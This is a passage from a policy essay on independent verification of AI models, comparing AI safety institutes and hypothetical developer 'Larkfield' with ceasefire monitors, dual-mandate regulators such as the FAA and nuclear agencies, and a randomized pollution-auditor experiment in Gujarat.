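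The tests may have mattered more than this account suggests. Transformer relies partly on unnamed sources, the administration has not published the results, and officials may have had secret intelligence that supported the same conclusion. Ministers can also have good reasons not to simply follow a laboratory's findings. A laboratory can measure how well a model attacks software, but not how a sudden withdrawal would affect hospitals or allied governments that use it. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing whether a minister weighed the evidence or never read it. If the law required the Commerce Secretary to consider CAISI's findings and publish a reply, much as recipients of the accident board's recommendations must reply, outsiders could at least see which had happened.

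Congress has considered something weaker. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in late June the House science committee approved a bill from Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law. This would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but it would not oblige anyone to act on its findings. The bill also asks for a study of whether the centre needs more powers and whether it should leave NIST. Some members of Congress have talked about moving it to another department, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth could conflict with safety. A different department might be more sympathetic, but it could still disregard the centre's tests. The earlier draft law went further because it would have had CAISI license private verifiers, so developers would at least have had to deal with someone CAISI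 had approved.

### Why the British institute seems to have more influence

The British institute, AISI, can't compel or punish anybody either, yet it appears to get more done than its American counterpart, CAISI. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none that CAISI found. Transformer also credits AISI with more influence over other parts of its government. The safety documents are an imperfect measure, because a company may leave findings out and CAISI may have reported some in secret. CAISI's earlier work on ChatGPT Agent shows that it can find serious flaws.

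Money is the most obvious difference. AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget, or almost six times counting CAISI's loan, and a much larger staff. That probably explains a good part of the gap in vulnerabilities found, since getting around good safeguards can take hours of expert work.

Access probably explains much less. Both institutes depend on the goodwill of the same American companies, and if anything CAISI has better access, since AISI lacked Mythos 5.1 for part of the autumn.

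The British institute also has better connections than CAISI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director from September 2025 was a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its results feed into the work of existing regulators. A worrying test result can therefore reach somebody with authority even though no law requires it to. CAISI lost one director after four days and the next within months, which left little time to build such relationships.

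Connections like these are fragile because they depend on who holds which job. They also raise the same question about independence as the American plan to bring CAISI's staff closer to the White House. One difference is that AISI still publishes, so others can notice if ministers ignore it.

It is hard to say how much each of these differences contributes with only two institutes to compare. British influence has also had an easier test, because ministers in London have not had to decide whether to take a leading American model off the market. Companies have therefore had less reason to dispute AISI's findings. In Washington that decision was worth a great deal of money, and the technical staff lost out to people with better political access. The same could happen in London if Parliament gives a regulator the power to stop a release.

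### What can stand in for a penalty

A verifier that cannot punish may still change behaviour if its findings harm the developer in some other way. Publicity is the cheapest method. Tompa suggests, according to the Institute for Work & Health, that naming employers who break safety rules might make the risk of inspection a better deterrent. Compliance rose when the ILO resumed naming Cambodian garment factories, which is some direct evidence for this. CAISI could no longer use publicity once the administration stopped its reports. A verifier that depends on developers for access also has to use publicity sparingly.

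Publishing a verifier's findings changes behaviour more when customers care about them. A bank or hospital that buys access to Wren could insist on seeing the verifier's report. But customers will care most about faults that hurt them, such as leaked data. They have less reason to care about a weakness that helps someone else make a pathogen, because it doesn't make Wren worse at the work they use it for.

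Insurers can raise a company's premium in response to a verifier's findings. In many countries an employer's premium for workplace injury insurance depends on its past claims, an arrangement called experience rating. *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* found moderate evidence that this reduces injuries. Larkfield stood to gain €20 million by releasing Wren without its filter, so an extra premium of €25 million for doing so would be enough to make it keep the filter, without any official taking a decision.

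AI developers do not produce the steady stream of small claims that experience rating needs. Larkfield might go ten years without one and then cause a loss that no insurer could pay. An insurer would have to set the premium from test results instead, which would give it a reason to want a thorough verifier. But unless a law or a large customer required insurance, Larkfield could avoid the extra cost by going without it.

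Courts could have a similar effect if victims can use the verifier's report to show that Larkfield knew about a danger. Damages would then work like a fine, though years later. But Larkfield would become as guarded with the verifier as with an enforcer. Legislators have not agreed on whether deterrence or openness matters more, since courts may consider some AI audits in California but not the accident board's reports. The California law is too new to have produced results.

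Governments can also give developers, at least those that want government business, a commercial reason to pass a verifier's tests by requiring public agencies to buy only models that have passed. But a government can use its purchases for other ends. Jordamøn recounts that in March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its safeguards for military use. A developer in that position would lose business for keeping a safeguard, however its models did on a verifier's tests.

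## Can monitors also use force? Evidence from peacekeeping

Customers, insurers and courts have little influence over an army. When ceasefire monitors report violations and nobody acts, the harshest remedy is to allow the monitors or soldiers working alongside them to fight. The UN has tried this several times since the end of the Cold War. Two European missions that stayed unarmed are a useful comparison.

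### Consent, impartiality and limited force

The UN sent its first military observers to the Middle East in 1948 to watch a truce between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Such observers are normally unarmed. Armed peacekeepers followed in 1956, during the Suez crisis. Three rules grew out of these early missions, and the UN still teaches them to staff in its *Principles of UN Peacekeeping* (2026). The parties to the conflict must consent to the mission, the mission must not take sides, and its members may use force only in self-defence or in defence of the mandate. The last phrase reflects a change in 1973, when the UN decided that self-defence included resisting forceful attempts to stop peacekeepers from doing their job.

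A local commander could easily kidnap an observer at a roadblock but usually has no reason to. The commander's leaders agreed to the mission, the observer also reports the other side's violations, and a report does no immediate harm. If the observer's colleagues start bombing, the pilots can use the observer's notes on where the guns are, and the commander has a reason to take the observer hostage.

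UN Peacekeeping's *Principles of peacekeeping* warns that a mission without consent risks becoming a party to the conflict. Consent can also end after a mission has arrived. According to Bardalai (2022), the parties usually withdraw it after the mission fails to stay impartial and loses credibility as a result.

A factual report can have the same result. In May 2023 the UN published an investigation by its human rights staff in Mali, which concluded that Malian troops and foreign fighters had killed at least 500 people in the village of Moura. The government accused the investigators of spying and a month later told the whole mission to leave, though it had also quarrelled with the mission about much else.

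### Somalia, 1993

In Somalia, the UN moved to enforcement after an arms inspection. A new UN force took over in May 1993 with orders to disarm the country's militias, by force if necessary. On 5 June its Pakistani soldiers inspected weapons stores in Mogadishu belonging to Mohamed Farah Aidid, the city's most powerful militia leader. One store was at the radio station, and Aidid's supporters suspected that the UN really meant to shut the station down. An official of Aidid's group had been told of the inspection the day before and had replied that it meant war. Gunmen attacked the Pakistanis in several parts of the city and killed 24 of them.

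The Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" against those responsible, and the mission offered a reward for Aidid. The mission was now hunting the leader of one of the factions it was supposed to reconcile. On 3 October, American troops under separate American command raided a meeting of Aidid's aides. Eighteen Americans and hundreds of Somalis died in the battle that followed. The United States left within six months and the UN a year later. A UN commission of inquiry recommended that the organisation stop attempting enforcement in civil wars.

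Trevor Findlay, who led a research project on peacekeeping at the Swedish institute SIPRI, thinks such missions ran into trouble because the UN gave enforcement to forces designed for the fairly safe work of monitoring borders. Somalia fits that explanation well, but it is weaker evidence that monitors lose access when they use force, because the gunmen attacked the inspection before the hunt for Aidid began.

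### Bosnia, 1995

Bosnia provides much more direct evidence. In February 1994, under threat of NATO air strikes, Bosnian Serb forces placed many of their heavy guns around Sarajevo in collection points monitored by the UN. In May 1995 they took some back and used them. The UN, whose staff had been counting the guns, asked NATO to bomb, and aircraft hit an ammunition depot near Pale, the Bosnian Serb headquarters, on 25 and 26 May.

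Bosnian Serb soldiers then seized several hundred UN personnel. They chained some of the unarmed military observers to likely targets and showed them on television. The air strikes stopped, and the Bosnian Serbs released the last hostages in mid-June.

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, a town the UN had declared a safe area and garrisoned with a few hundred lightly armed Dutch soldiers, and murdered about 8,000 men and boys. They had captured some of the Dutch and threatened to kill them if NATO kept bombing. The UN force was too weak to protect anybody, and the UN was afraid to use NATO's air power because the Serbs could capture or kill its people.

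NATO began a much larger bombing campaign on 30 August. By then the UN had pulled its people out of the most exposed posts and brought heavy artillery to the hills near Sarajevo, so the Bosnian Serbs could not take peacekeepers hostage as they had in May. The bombing, together with Croatian and Bosnian advances on the ground, helped to produce a peace agreement in November. Force worked in Bosnia once the monitors were no longer easy to capture.

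### A fighting brigade in Congo

The UN went further in eastern Congo after a rebel group called M23 captured the city of Goma in November 2012 while UN troops stood by. The Security Council responded in March 2013 by adding a brigade of about 3,000 soldiers to the existing mission and ordering it to "neutralise" armed groups, alone or with the Congolese army. The Council described this as an exception that left the principles of peacekeeping intact, but Tull (2016) argues in *United Nations Peacekeeping and the Use of Force* that the mandate abandoned impartiality.

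M23 had been defeated by early November 2013. The Congolese army did most of the fighting and lost 201 soldiers in the October offensive, while the UN lost three, according to VOA. The brigade supplied fuel, medical evacuation and planning as well as troops. Tull gives equal weight to international pressure on Rwanda to stop backing the rebels. The Congo Research Group (2022) similarly concluded from the UN's whole record in the country that where force succeeded, political conditions were usually already favourable.

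*In Search of Lost Peace* (Zeng, 2025) tries to measure what the new orders achieved. It divides the area into 130 squares about 55 kilometres wide and compares squares with UN bases to squares without them, before and after the change. Deaths fell by about 22% more in the squares with bases. Deaths in clashes between armed groups or with the army fell by 31%, but there was no clear improvement in attacks on civilians. The first two results are only weakly significant. The "after" period also ends in September 2013, so it excludes the October offensive, the brigade's one big success.

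The brigade did little afterwards. At the end of 2015 there were still 81 armed groups in the two Kivu provinces, and the planned operation against the largest had never happened. South Africa and Tanzania, which had proposed the brigade, mainly wanted to rid Congo's president of M23. Oddly, the brigade also made the rest of the mission more passive, and Tull calls it "Valium" for the mission. Many of the ordinary UN units decided that active peacekeeping was now the brigade's job, and some refused orders to patrol more.

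It is harder to say how much the use of force harmed the mission's unarmed staff, because the warnings about it were forecasts, not counts of attacks. The International Peace Institute warned that rebels might take revenge on them. MSF, the medical charity, expected people to see the UN as a combatant, which would have consequences for aid workers too. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the defeat of M23 at first improved the mission's public image but also raised expectations that the mission later failed to meet. M23 regrouped and captured Goma again in January 2025.

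### Verifiers in Kosovo

The Kosovo Verification Mission was unarmed but depended on NATO's military force. In October 1998, NATO was threatening to bomb Yugoslavia over its war against ethnic Albanian guerrillas in Kosovo. The Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, agreed to withdraw some of his forces and admit up to 2,000 verifiers. They came from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia and the United States. The guerrillas had not signed the agreement.

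The verifiers checked troop movements and also acted as go-betweens. In January 1999 they negotiated the release of eight Yugoslav soldiers whom the guerrillas had captured. This helped a government that had accepted the mission under threat, and it might have made the verifiers more welcome.

Three days later the head of the mission, the American diplomat William Walker, visited the village of Račak, where about 45 Albanians lay dead. Walker told reporters that day that Yugoslav forces had committed a massacre. Yugoslavia, which said the dead were guerrillas, ordered him to leave but backed down under international pressure. Human Rights Watch's investigation supported Walker's account. Even so, he had blamed Yugoslav forces within a few hours of seeing the evidence, while NATO was looking for a reason to act.

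The OSCE withdrew its verifiers on 20 March, and NATO started bombing four days later. In March 2000 The Sunday Times reported that CIA officers had worked among the verifiers and had helped the guerrillas. Walker told the paper that the agency could have placed people in the mission but that nobody had said so. The allegation resembles the one about American eavesdropping on the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq, though there is less public evidence for the CIA's role in Kosovo. A government could be suspicious even without proof, because the verifiers had spent months learning the roads and positions of an army that NATO then attacked.

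### Truces for repairs in Ukraine

The OSCE's next large monitoring mission had less to do with force. In March 2014 all 57 members, including Russia and Ukraine, agreed to send unarmed civilian monitors to Ukraine to report facts and encourage dialogue. The monitors had no power to make anyone stop shooting. In 2017 they recorded about 400,000 ceasefire violations.

Their reports could still indicate who was responsible for an attack. After rockets killed about 30 people in the city of Mariupol in January 2015, monitors examined the craters and worked out that the rockets had come from areas held by Russian-backed separatists, though they named no unit or commander.

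The monitors' most practical work was arranging local truces. If shelling cut the power to a pumping station between the lines, the monitors asked commanders on both sides to promise a few hours without fire so that a crew could make repairs. They stationed patrols nearby during the work and reported any shooting. The Donetsk Filter Station, which cleaned water for more than 300,000 people on both sides of the front, depended heavily on these truces. The truces often failed, and some crews came under fire.

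This work gave commanders a reason to talk to the monitors, since their own towns needed water too. It did little harm to the mission's impartiality because both sides benefited and the monitors did not do the repairs. It took staff time and kept people close to the front, but the mission's worst loss came on an ordinary patrol in April 2017, when a mine killed Joseph Stone, an American paramedic.

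Helping with repairs did not secure the monitors lasting access. Separatist forces restricted their movements for years, and the mission closed in March 2022 after Russia refused to extend its mandate. That September, a separatist court in Luhansk sentenced two of the mission's Ukrainian staff to 13 years in prison for treason. Although the monitors had only reported and helped with repairs, they were still vulnerable once the people in control no longer wanted them there.

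### Does peace last longer with peacekeepers?

Researchers have also compared large numbers of wars, which guards against basing a theory on a few disasters. *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (Fortna, 2004) examined 115 periods of peace in or after civil wars. War resumed in 42% of those without peacekeepers and 39% of those with them, so the simplest comparison suggests that peacekeeping makes little difference.

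Peace tends to last when one side has won outright, and the UN seldom sends peacekeepers to those countries. Because the UN takes harder cases, the overall figures hide a difference between countries with peacekeepers and those without. After the Cold War, fighting resumed in 11 of 30 cases without UN peacekeepers and 9 of 25 with them, almost the same rate. When wars with a clear winner are excluded, it resumed in 8 of 16 cases without them (50%) and 8 of 23 with them (35%).

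Fortna also adjusted for other possible factors, such as the number of deaths, the length of the war, the country's wealth and the size of its army. After 1989, the risk that war would resume at any given time was almost 70% lower while peacekeepers were present. It was 84% lower when peacekeepers were also credited with peace that lasted after they left. The estimates by type of mission are the most relevant to whether monitors should use force.

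| Type of mission | Cases since 1989 | Change in risk of renewed war, since 1989 | Change in risk, 1947–1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed observers | 7 | −81% | −80% |
| Lightly armed peacekeepers | 8 | −86% | −54% |
| Peacekeepers with a large civilian staff | 7 | −53% | −28% |
| Enforcement | 12 | −43% | +88% |

These figures seem to favour unarmed observers over troops with orders to fight, but there are very few missions of each type, so the apparent increase in risk under enforcement could easily be due to chance. Enforcement missions also went to more complicated wars. Every enforcement mission after the Cold War went to a war with at least three factions, and no adjustment can fully correct for that.

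Studies of wars still in progress, however, suggest that troops reduce battle deaths more than observers or police do. *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars* summarises an analysis by Hultman, Kathman and Shannon of all African civil wars from 1992 to 2011. Fighting between a government and a rebel group caused an average of almost 22 battle deaths a month when no UN troops were present, and about six when there were 10,000. Adding observers or police did not bring a similar reduction.

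*United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (2013), by the same researchers, examined attacks on civilians using monthly figures from African conflicts between 1991 and 2008. More troops and police were associated with fewer killings, but more observers were associated with more killings, as the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Do UN Peacekeepers Stop Atrocities?* points out.

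A correlation between observer missions and civilian deaths does not show that observers cause those deaths. Governments may send a few observers to a dangerous place because they will not risk troops there. They may also pull troops out as the killing gets worse, as in Rwanda in April 1994, when the Security Council voted during the genocide to cut its force from about 2,500 to 270. Either pattern would produce a correlation between small, weak missions and high death tolls even if observers had no effect. Observers may also raise the recorded toll by documenting deaths that would otherwise be missed.

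The two sets of results can be reconciled because they cover different stages of conflict. Fortna studied whether peace lasted after the fighting had stopped, when each side may want peace but fear a surprise attack. An observer can reassure both. Hultman and colleagues studied armies that were still fighting and already knew what the enemy was doing. Soldiers standing between them could make an attack harder, while an observer could only record it.

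Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed the later research in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*. Despite known problems with the data, they considered the overall benefit well enough established for researchers to move on to how and when peacekeeping works. Zeng's results for Africa from 1994 to 2020 are less encouraging. Fighting became less likely in areas where peacekeepers had bases, but deaths rose after the peacekeepers left. The choice of sites may bias this comparison in the opposite direction from Fortna's, making peacekeeping look more effective than it was. Within a country, peacekeepers tend to arrive after the violence has peaked and to settle near large towns, so their areas may have been getting safer anyway.

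### Mandates and means

When Hultman and colleagues wrote about South Sudan, the Security Council had authorised 12,500 troops for the country, but only about 7,800 were there. Two UN reviews recommended ways to close gaps like this. The first, led by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi, appeared in 2000, after Rwanda and Srebrenica. It advised the Council to keep a resolution in draft until governments had promised enough troops to carry it out. It also said UN officials should tell the Council what it needed to know, even when the news was unwelcome.

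Brahimi's panel did not want peacekeepers to stand by during a massacre. In a passage quoted by Blocq, in *The Effectiveness of Peacekeeping during Civil War*, peacekeepers who witness violence against civilians are presumed to be allowed to stop it "within their means". The passage also mentions the expectation of protection that a mission creates by being there. A mission that cannot meet this expectation may leave people worse off than if they had fled.

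The second review, led by former East Timor president José Ramos-Horta, found in 2015 that mandates still exceeded what missions could do. It proposed setting mandates in two stages, starting with a political goal and adding detailed tasks only after planners had studied the country. It urged extreme caution about ordering missions to fight particular groups.

The Brazilian general Carlos Alberto dos Santos Cruz, who had commanded the UN force in Congo, drew a different lesson. His 2017 report argued that peacekeepers who fail to defeat attackers will lose more lives, according to The Global Observatory. *The Evolution of the Use of Force in Peacekeeping* (Dorn and Langille, 2023) lists Sierra Leone, Congo, Haiti and the Central African Republic among the places where the UN has shown since 2000 that it can use force. This is compatible with both reviews, which objected mainly to promising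 force without supplying it. But more troops would not solve a problem that the Dutch institute Clingendael raises in *The tricky business of using greater force in UN peace operations*, which is that the UN will probably fight only some groups, some of the time, and those groups will stop regarding it as a neutral broker.

### Locked doors instead of hostages

An AI verifier faces a problem similar to the one in Bosnia, because Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, can retaliate against it when somebody acts against Larkfield. Inspectors are unlikely to be chained to a bunker, but Larkfield can cancel their logins, and a government can refuse them visas or arrest local staff. If a regulator blocks the release of Wren, Larkfield may lock the evaluators out of its offices the next day, just when the regulator needs to know whether Larkfield is obeying.

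NATO could wait for the UN to move its people, but evaluators who leave Larkfield's offices can no longer see what happens there. They need to prepare differently, and can do so by regularly copying logs and test results to a place Larkfield does not control. The law can also require Larkfield to maintain access during a dispute, with a separate penalty for cutting it off.

That remedy needs a court or regulator that Larkfield has to obey. Most domestic regulators can rely on one, which is why factory inspectors can issue a fine and still come back the following year. An international verifier dealing with a powerful state cannot, much like the OSCE in Ukraine. The peacekeeping record is therefore a poor argument against letting a national AI regulator punish companies, but a much better one against giving an international inspectorate coercive powers over governments that can expel it.

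The statistics on troops and observers apply only loosely to AI, since no AI inspector can stand between two companies as soldiers stand between two armies. They do suggest that reporting alone is most useful when each side is willing to comply but fears that the other will cheat. If Larkfield and a rival agree to wait 60 days before using a new model to build its successor, and both are willing to wait but distrust each other, a verifier that can only report may be all they need. It would be much less useful against a developer that had already decided to break the agreement.

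The truces arranged for repairs in Ukraine suggest a modest operational role for such a verifier. Suppose it discovered an attack that works on the models of four competing developers. If one developer fixed its own model and then published the details, attackers could use them against the other three. The verifier could get all four to keep the attack secret until each had a working fix, and could test the fixes as they arrived. Each developer would gain something from working with the verifier, which would not have to write the fixes itself.

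Peacekeeping in Congo suggests a risk in adding an enforcement unit to a testing institute. Testers who used to press Larkfield to fix a weakness might leave that to the new unit, which might pursue only one or two famous cases. Managers would have to tell the testers clearly that they still had their old duties.

Brahimi's advice about means applies almost unchanged to AI bodies. The EU AI Office, for instance, has wide powers but a small staff, which the public may not know. People who hear that a regulator can block dangerous models may assume that if Wren is on sale, someone has checked it.

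## Do other duties and sources of income bias a verifier's findings?

Some AI evaluators are paid by the developers they test, unlike ceasefire monitors, who are not paid by the armies they watch. Government institutes are often part of ministries that want the AI industry to grow. Sceptics of giving verifiers wider roles expect such ties to distort their findings. This could happen in two ways.

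A body with several goals may neglect the one that is hardest to measure. Suppose the institute that tests Wren, the hypothetical model, must also help companies adopt AI. Its minister can count the companies it helped last year but not the weaknesses its testers missed, at least until somebody exploits one. If the minister bases the budget on what can be counted, a sensible director moves two of the ten testers to helping companies, and perhaps two more the next year. Every report may still be honest, but the testing behind it becomes less thorough.

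A verifier may also run a test but soften its findings about anyone it depends on. For example, if Larkfield, Wren's developer, is about to renew the verifier's contract, the verifier might judge a few borderline answers leniently and report 9 harmful answers, just within the limit, instead of 12.

The two problems need different remedies. A protected budget would keep the testers working, but it would not stop them from skewing results in a client's favor. Ending client payments would not help an institute whose minister judges it only by how many companies it helps.

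### Regulators that also promoted an industry

The US Atomic Energy Commission both developed nuclear power and licensed the plants. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) recounts that by the early 1970s critics had been complaining for years that the commission's rules were too weak to prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one. The commission also seems to have neglected safety research, moving money from research on the safety of ordinary reactors to a new type it favoured, the breeder. In small-scale tests in Idaho in the winter of 1970–71, emergency cooling water failed to reach the core as expected. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts expressed doubts about the cooling systems it was approving.

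Congress split the commission in 1974, giving safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to another agency. The regulator had its own research office, so safety research no longer competed directly with the breeder for money. But most of the regulator's staff had come from the old commission. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived and that the regulator had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

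Japan had a similar arrangement until the Fukushima disaster of March 2011. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2011 a power company admitted that the agency had asked it in 2007 to fill a public meeting with supporters of the company's plans. A parliamentary inquiry found that the agency had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, but had not made the owner prepare for one. The inquiry blamed the disaster on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner.

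The government replaced the agency in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The law also restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority wrote stricter standards and required every reactor to meet them before restarting. In November 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, because an active fault might lie under the reactor at Tsuruga. The old agency would have been very unlikely to do this. But any regulator would probably have become stricter after three meltdowns, so it's unclear how much the split contributed.

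The US Minerals Management Service sold leases for offshore drilling, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started a spill of several million barrels of oil. Within about a month, the interior secretary said the service had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and announced that he would divide it. By October 2011 three separate agencies had taken over its work. But in 2016 Congress's audit office reported that the new safety bureau still had long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

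### Checks by the manufacturer's own staff

The FAA, which regulates American aviation, also had a double mandate. A 1958 law required it to promote aviation as well as keep it safe. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people, Congress removed the duty to promote, although the FAA must still "encourage" civil aviation.

The FAA kept another tie to the industry. It has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees check on its behalf. Under rules adopted in 2005, an approved manufacturer could select and manage these employees itself.

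The FAA left much of the safety assessment of new flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing. A faulty reading from a single sensor could make the software push the aircraft's nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators later found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known about problems and not told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people in this role and banned manufacturers from interfering with their work.

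Delegation has advantages, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any official could. These failures came more than 20 years after the FAA had lost its duty to promote aviation, so who employs the people doing the checks may matter more than whether the regulator is also charged with promoting the industry.

### Did combined duties cause the failures?

These cases are a poor sample because they are famous for having gone wrong. After a disaster, people look for something odd about the regulator, and a double mandate is easy to find. Regulators with a double mandate and no disaster get much less attention.

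Carrigan therefore compared a broad set of American federal agencies, using scores the White House budget office gave federal programmes in the 2000s for how well they met their goals. Regulators with other important duties did worse than the other agencies. Carrigan also used a survey of federal employees to examine whether unclear goals explained the difference. A later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people. An agency that had to both help and police Larkfield would be in that position.

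So the common belief is partly right. However, the scores measure whether agencies reached their goals, and an agency can reach its goals while its inspectors write dishonest reports. Governments also do not assign duties at random, and may give several to agencies whose work is difficult anyway.

Carrigan concluded that one agency with two conflicting jobs can still do better than two agencies with one job each. Selling a drilling lease and regulating the well both require knowledge of the seabed, which separate agencies have to pass back and forth. Separating the staff within one agency reduces the conflict but also loses some of the benefit of shared knowledge.

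Carrigan's study of the Minerals Management Service also weakens the usual explanation for the oil spill. Most of the agency's revenue staff worked in Colorado, while the Gulf's drilling inspectors worked in Louisiana, so the two groups had few chances to influence each other. Carrigan examined budgets and congressional hearings from the early 1980s to 2009, along with opinion polls, and attributed much of the agency's emphasis on production to politicians and a public who wanted more oil. A separate regulator would have faced the same pressure. *Structured to Fail?* (2017), the book that grew out of this work, disputes that the regulators' structure explains the Gulf spill, Fukushima and the financial crisis.

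Congress accepted some of this reasoning after the financial crisis. Critics said the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had been too busy with monetary policy to supervise banks properly, and might go easy on struggling banks to hide its own mistakes. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, replied that overseeing large banks required the Fed's expertise and that supervising them informed its other decisions. In 2010 Congress left bank supervision with the Fed but created a senior post to run it. Congress also moved consumer protection, which several agencies had neglected, to a new bureau.

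### The nuclear agency's technical aid

The IAEA gives technical aid to many of the countries it inspects. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) found that countries that had received its help with the nuclear fuel cycle (making and handling reactor fuel) were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Some of this knowledge is useful for both reactors and weapons. But a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for this help, and no statistical adjustment can fully rule out that explanation.

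Other researchers doubt that civil nuclear work is so dangerous. Hymans (2011) argued that international cooperation can hold back a developing country's capacity to make weapons. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely than others to seek weapons or, when they did seek them, to succeed. Miller suggests that an energy programme's foreign suppliers and visible sites make a secret weapons project easier to detect, and that having such a programme makes sanctions more damaging. These findings do not directly contradict Brown and Kaplow, because Miller studied power programmes, many of which received little help from the agency, and aid with the most sensitive processes could still be risky.

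Aid may even help inspectors gain access. Getmansky's *Who Gets What from IOs?* found that countries that accepted tougher inspections were more likely to receive the agency's aid, but only if they did not share American policy preferences. The agency may have used aid to reward access, or countries that cooperated on inspections may also have been more likely to cooperate on aid.

None of these studies shows that inspectors were more lenient towards countries the agency had helped. Testing that would require comparing the agency's findings about aided and unaided countries that had committed similar violations, and very few violations are known. There is more evidence that the agency's other duties caused some neglect. Roberts writes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows?* that conflicting goals sometimes slowed the adoption of new inspection tools.

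### The Gujarat audit experiment

Another experiment in Gujarat gives much stronger evidence about payment. From 1996, factories there that were likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the factory's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories had gone to court to abolish the system, complaining that the regulator did not follow up on the reports, and that the regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use.

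The system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified auditors and re-examined their qualifications every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed a false report. But each factory still chose and paid its auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

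The researchers studied 473 factories around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, for two years. They chose about half at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
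- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for dust and smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of factories just below the limit, compared with 19% in the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings.

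Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly five or six in 100. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at factories in the new system than at factories that hired them directly, so the change did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. For one common measure of water pollution, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and most of it was at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, so many of these factories were still breaking the law, though by a smaller margin.

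The average improvement depends partly on a few factories with extremely high readings. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, because the same factories had polluted heavily before.

Somebody also had to act on the honest reports. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten, so a dirty factory had good reason to worry about an accurate reading. In the same researchers' other Gujarat experiment, extra inspections had achieved little. Together, the two experiments suggest that the quality of information mattered more than the number of visits.

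The main uncertainty is which part of the new system worked, because the researchers introduced the first three parts together. The link between pay and accuracy came later, and reported pollution jumped when it started, which suggests the link helped. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate when the engineers had recently re-checked one of their factories, which is tentative evidence that re-checks help on their own. In theory, the parts support each other. For example, if factories still chose their auditors, one known to be lenient would keep getting work.

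### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators?

Several AI policies resemble the old Gujarat system. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised at the White House to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The promise is voluntary, and evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out.

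People who defend direct payment usually rely on the evaluator's reputation. They argue that an auditor with a hundred clients would be foolish to lie for one of them, because it could lose the other ninety-nine. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) lists several conditions for this argument to hold, including that outsiders can tell when an auditor has failed and that no single client is too important to the auditor.

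Suppose Larkfield pays an evaluator €1 million a year and will leave if it gets a bad report. If the evaluator also earns €6 million from other clients and would lose all of it if caught lying, a chance of detection above one in six is enough to keep it honest. If it has only one other client, who also pays €1 million, it would gain nothing by being honest even if lying were certain to be detected, because it would lose €1 million either way. There are only a few frontier developers, so evaluators are likely to have few other clients.

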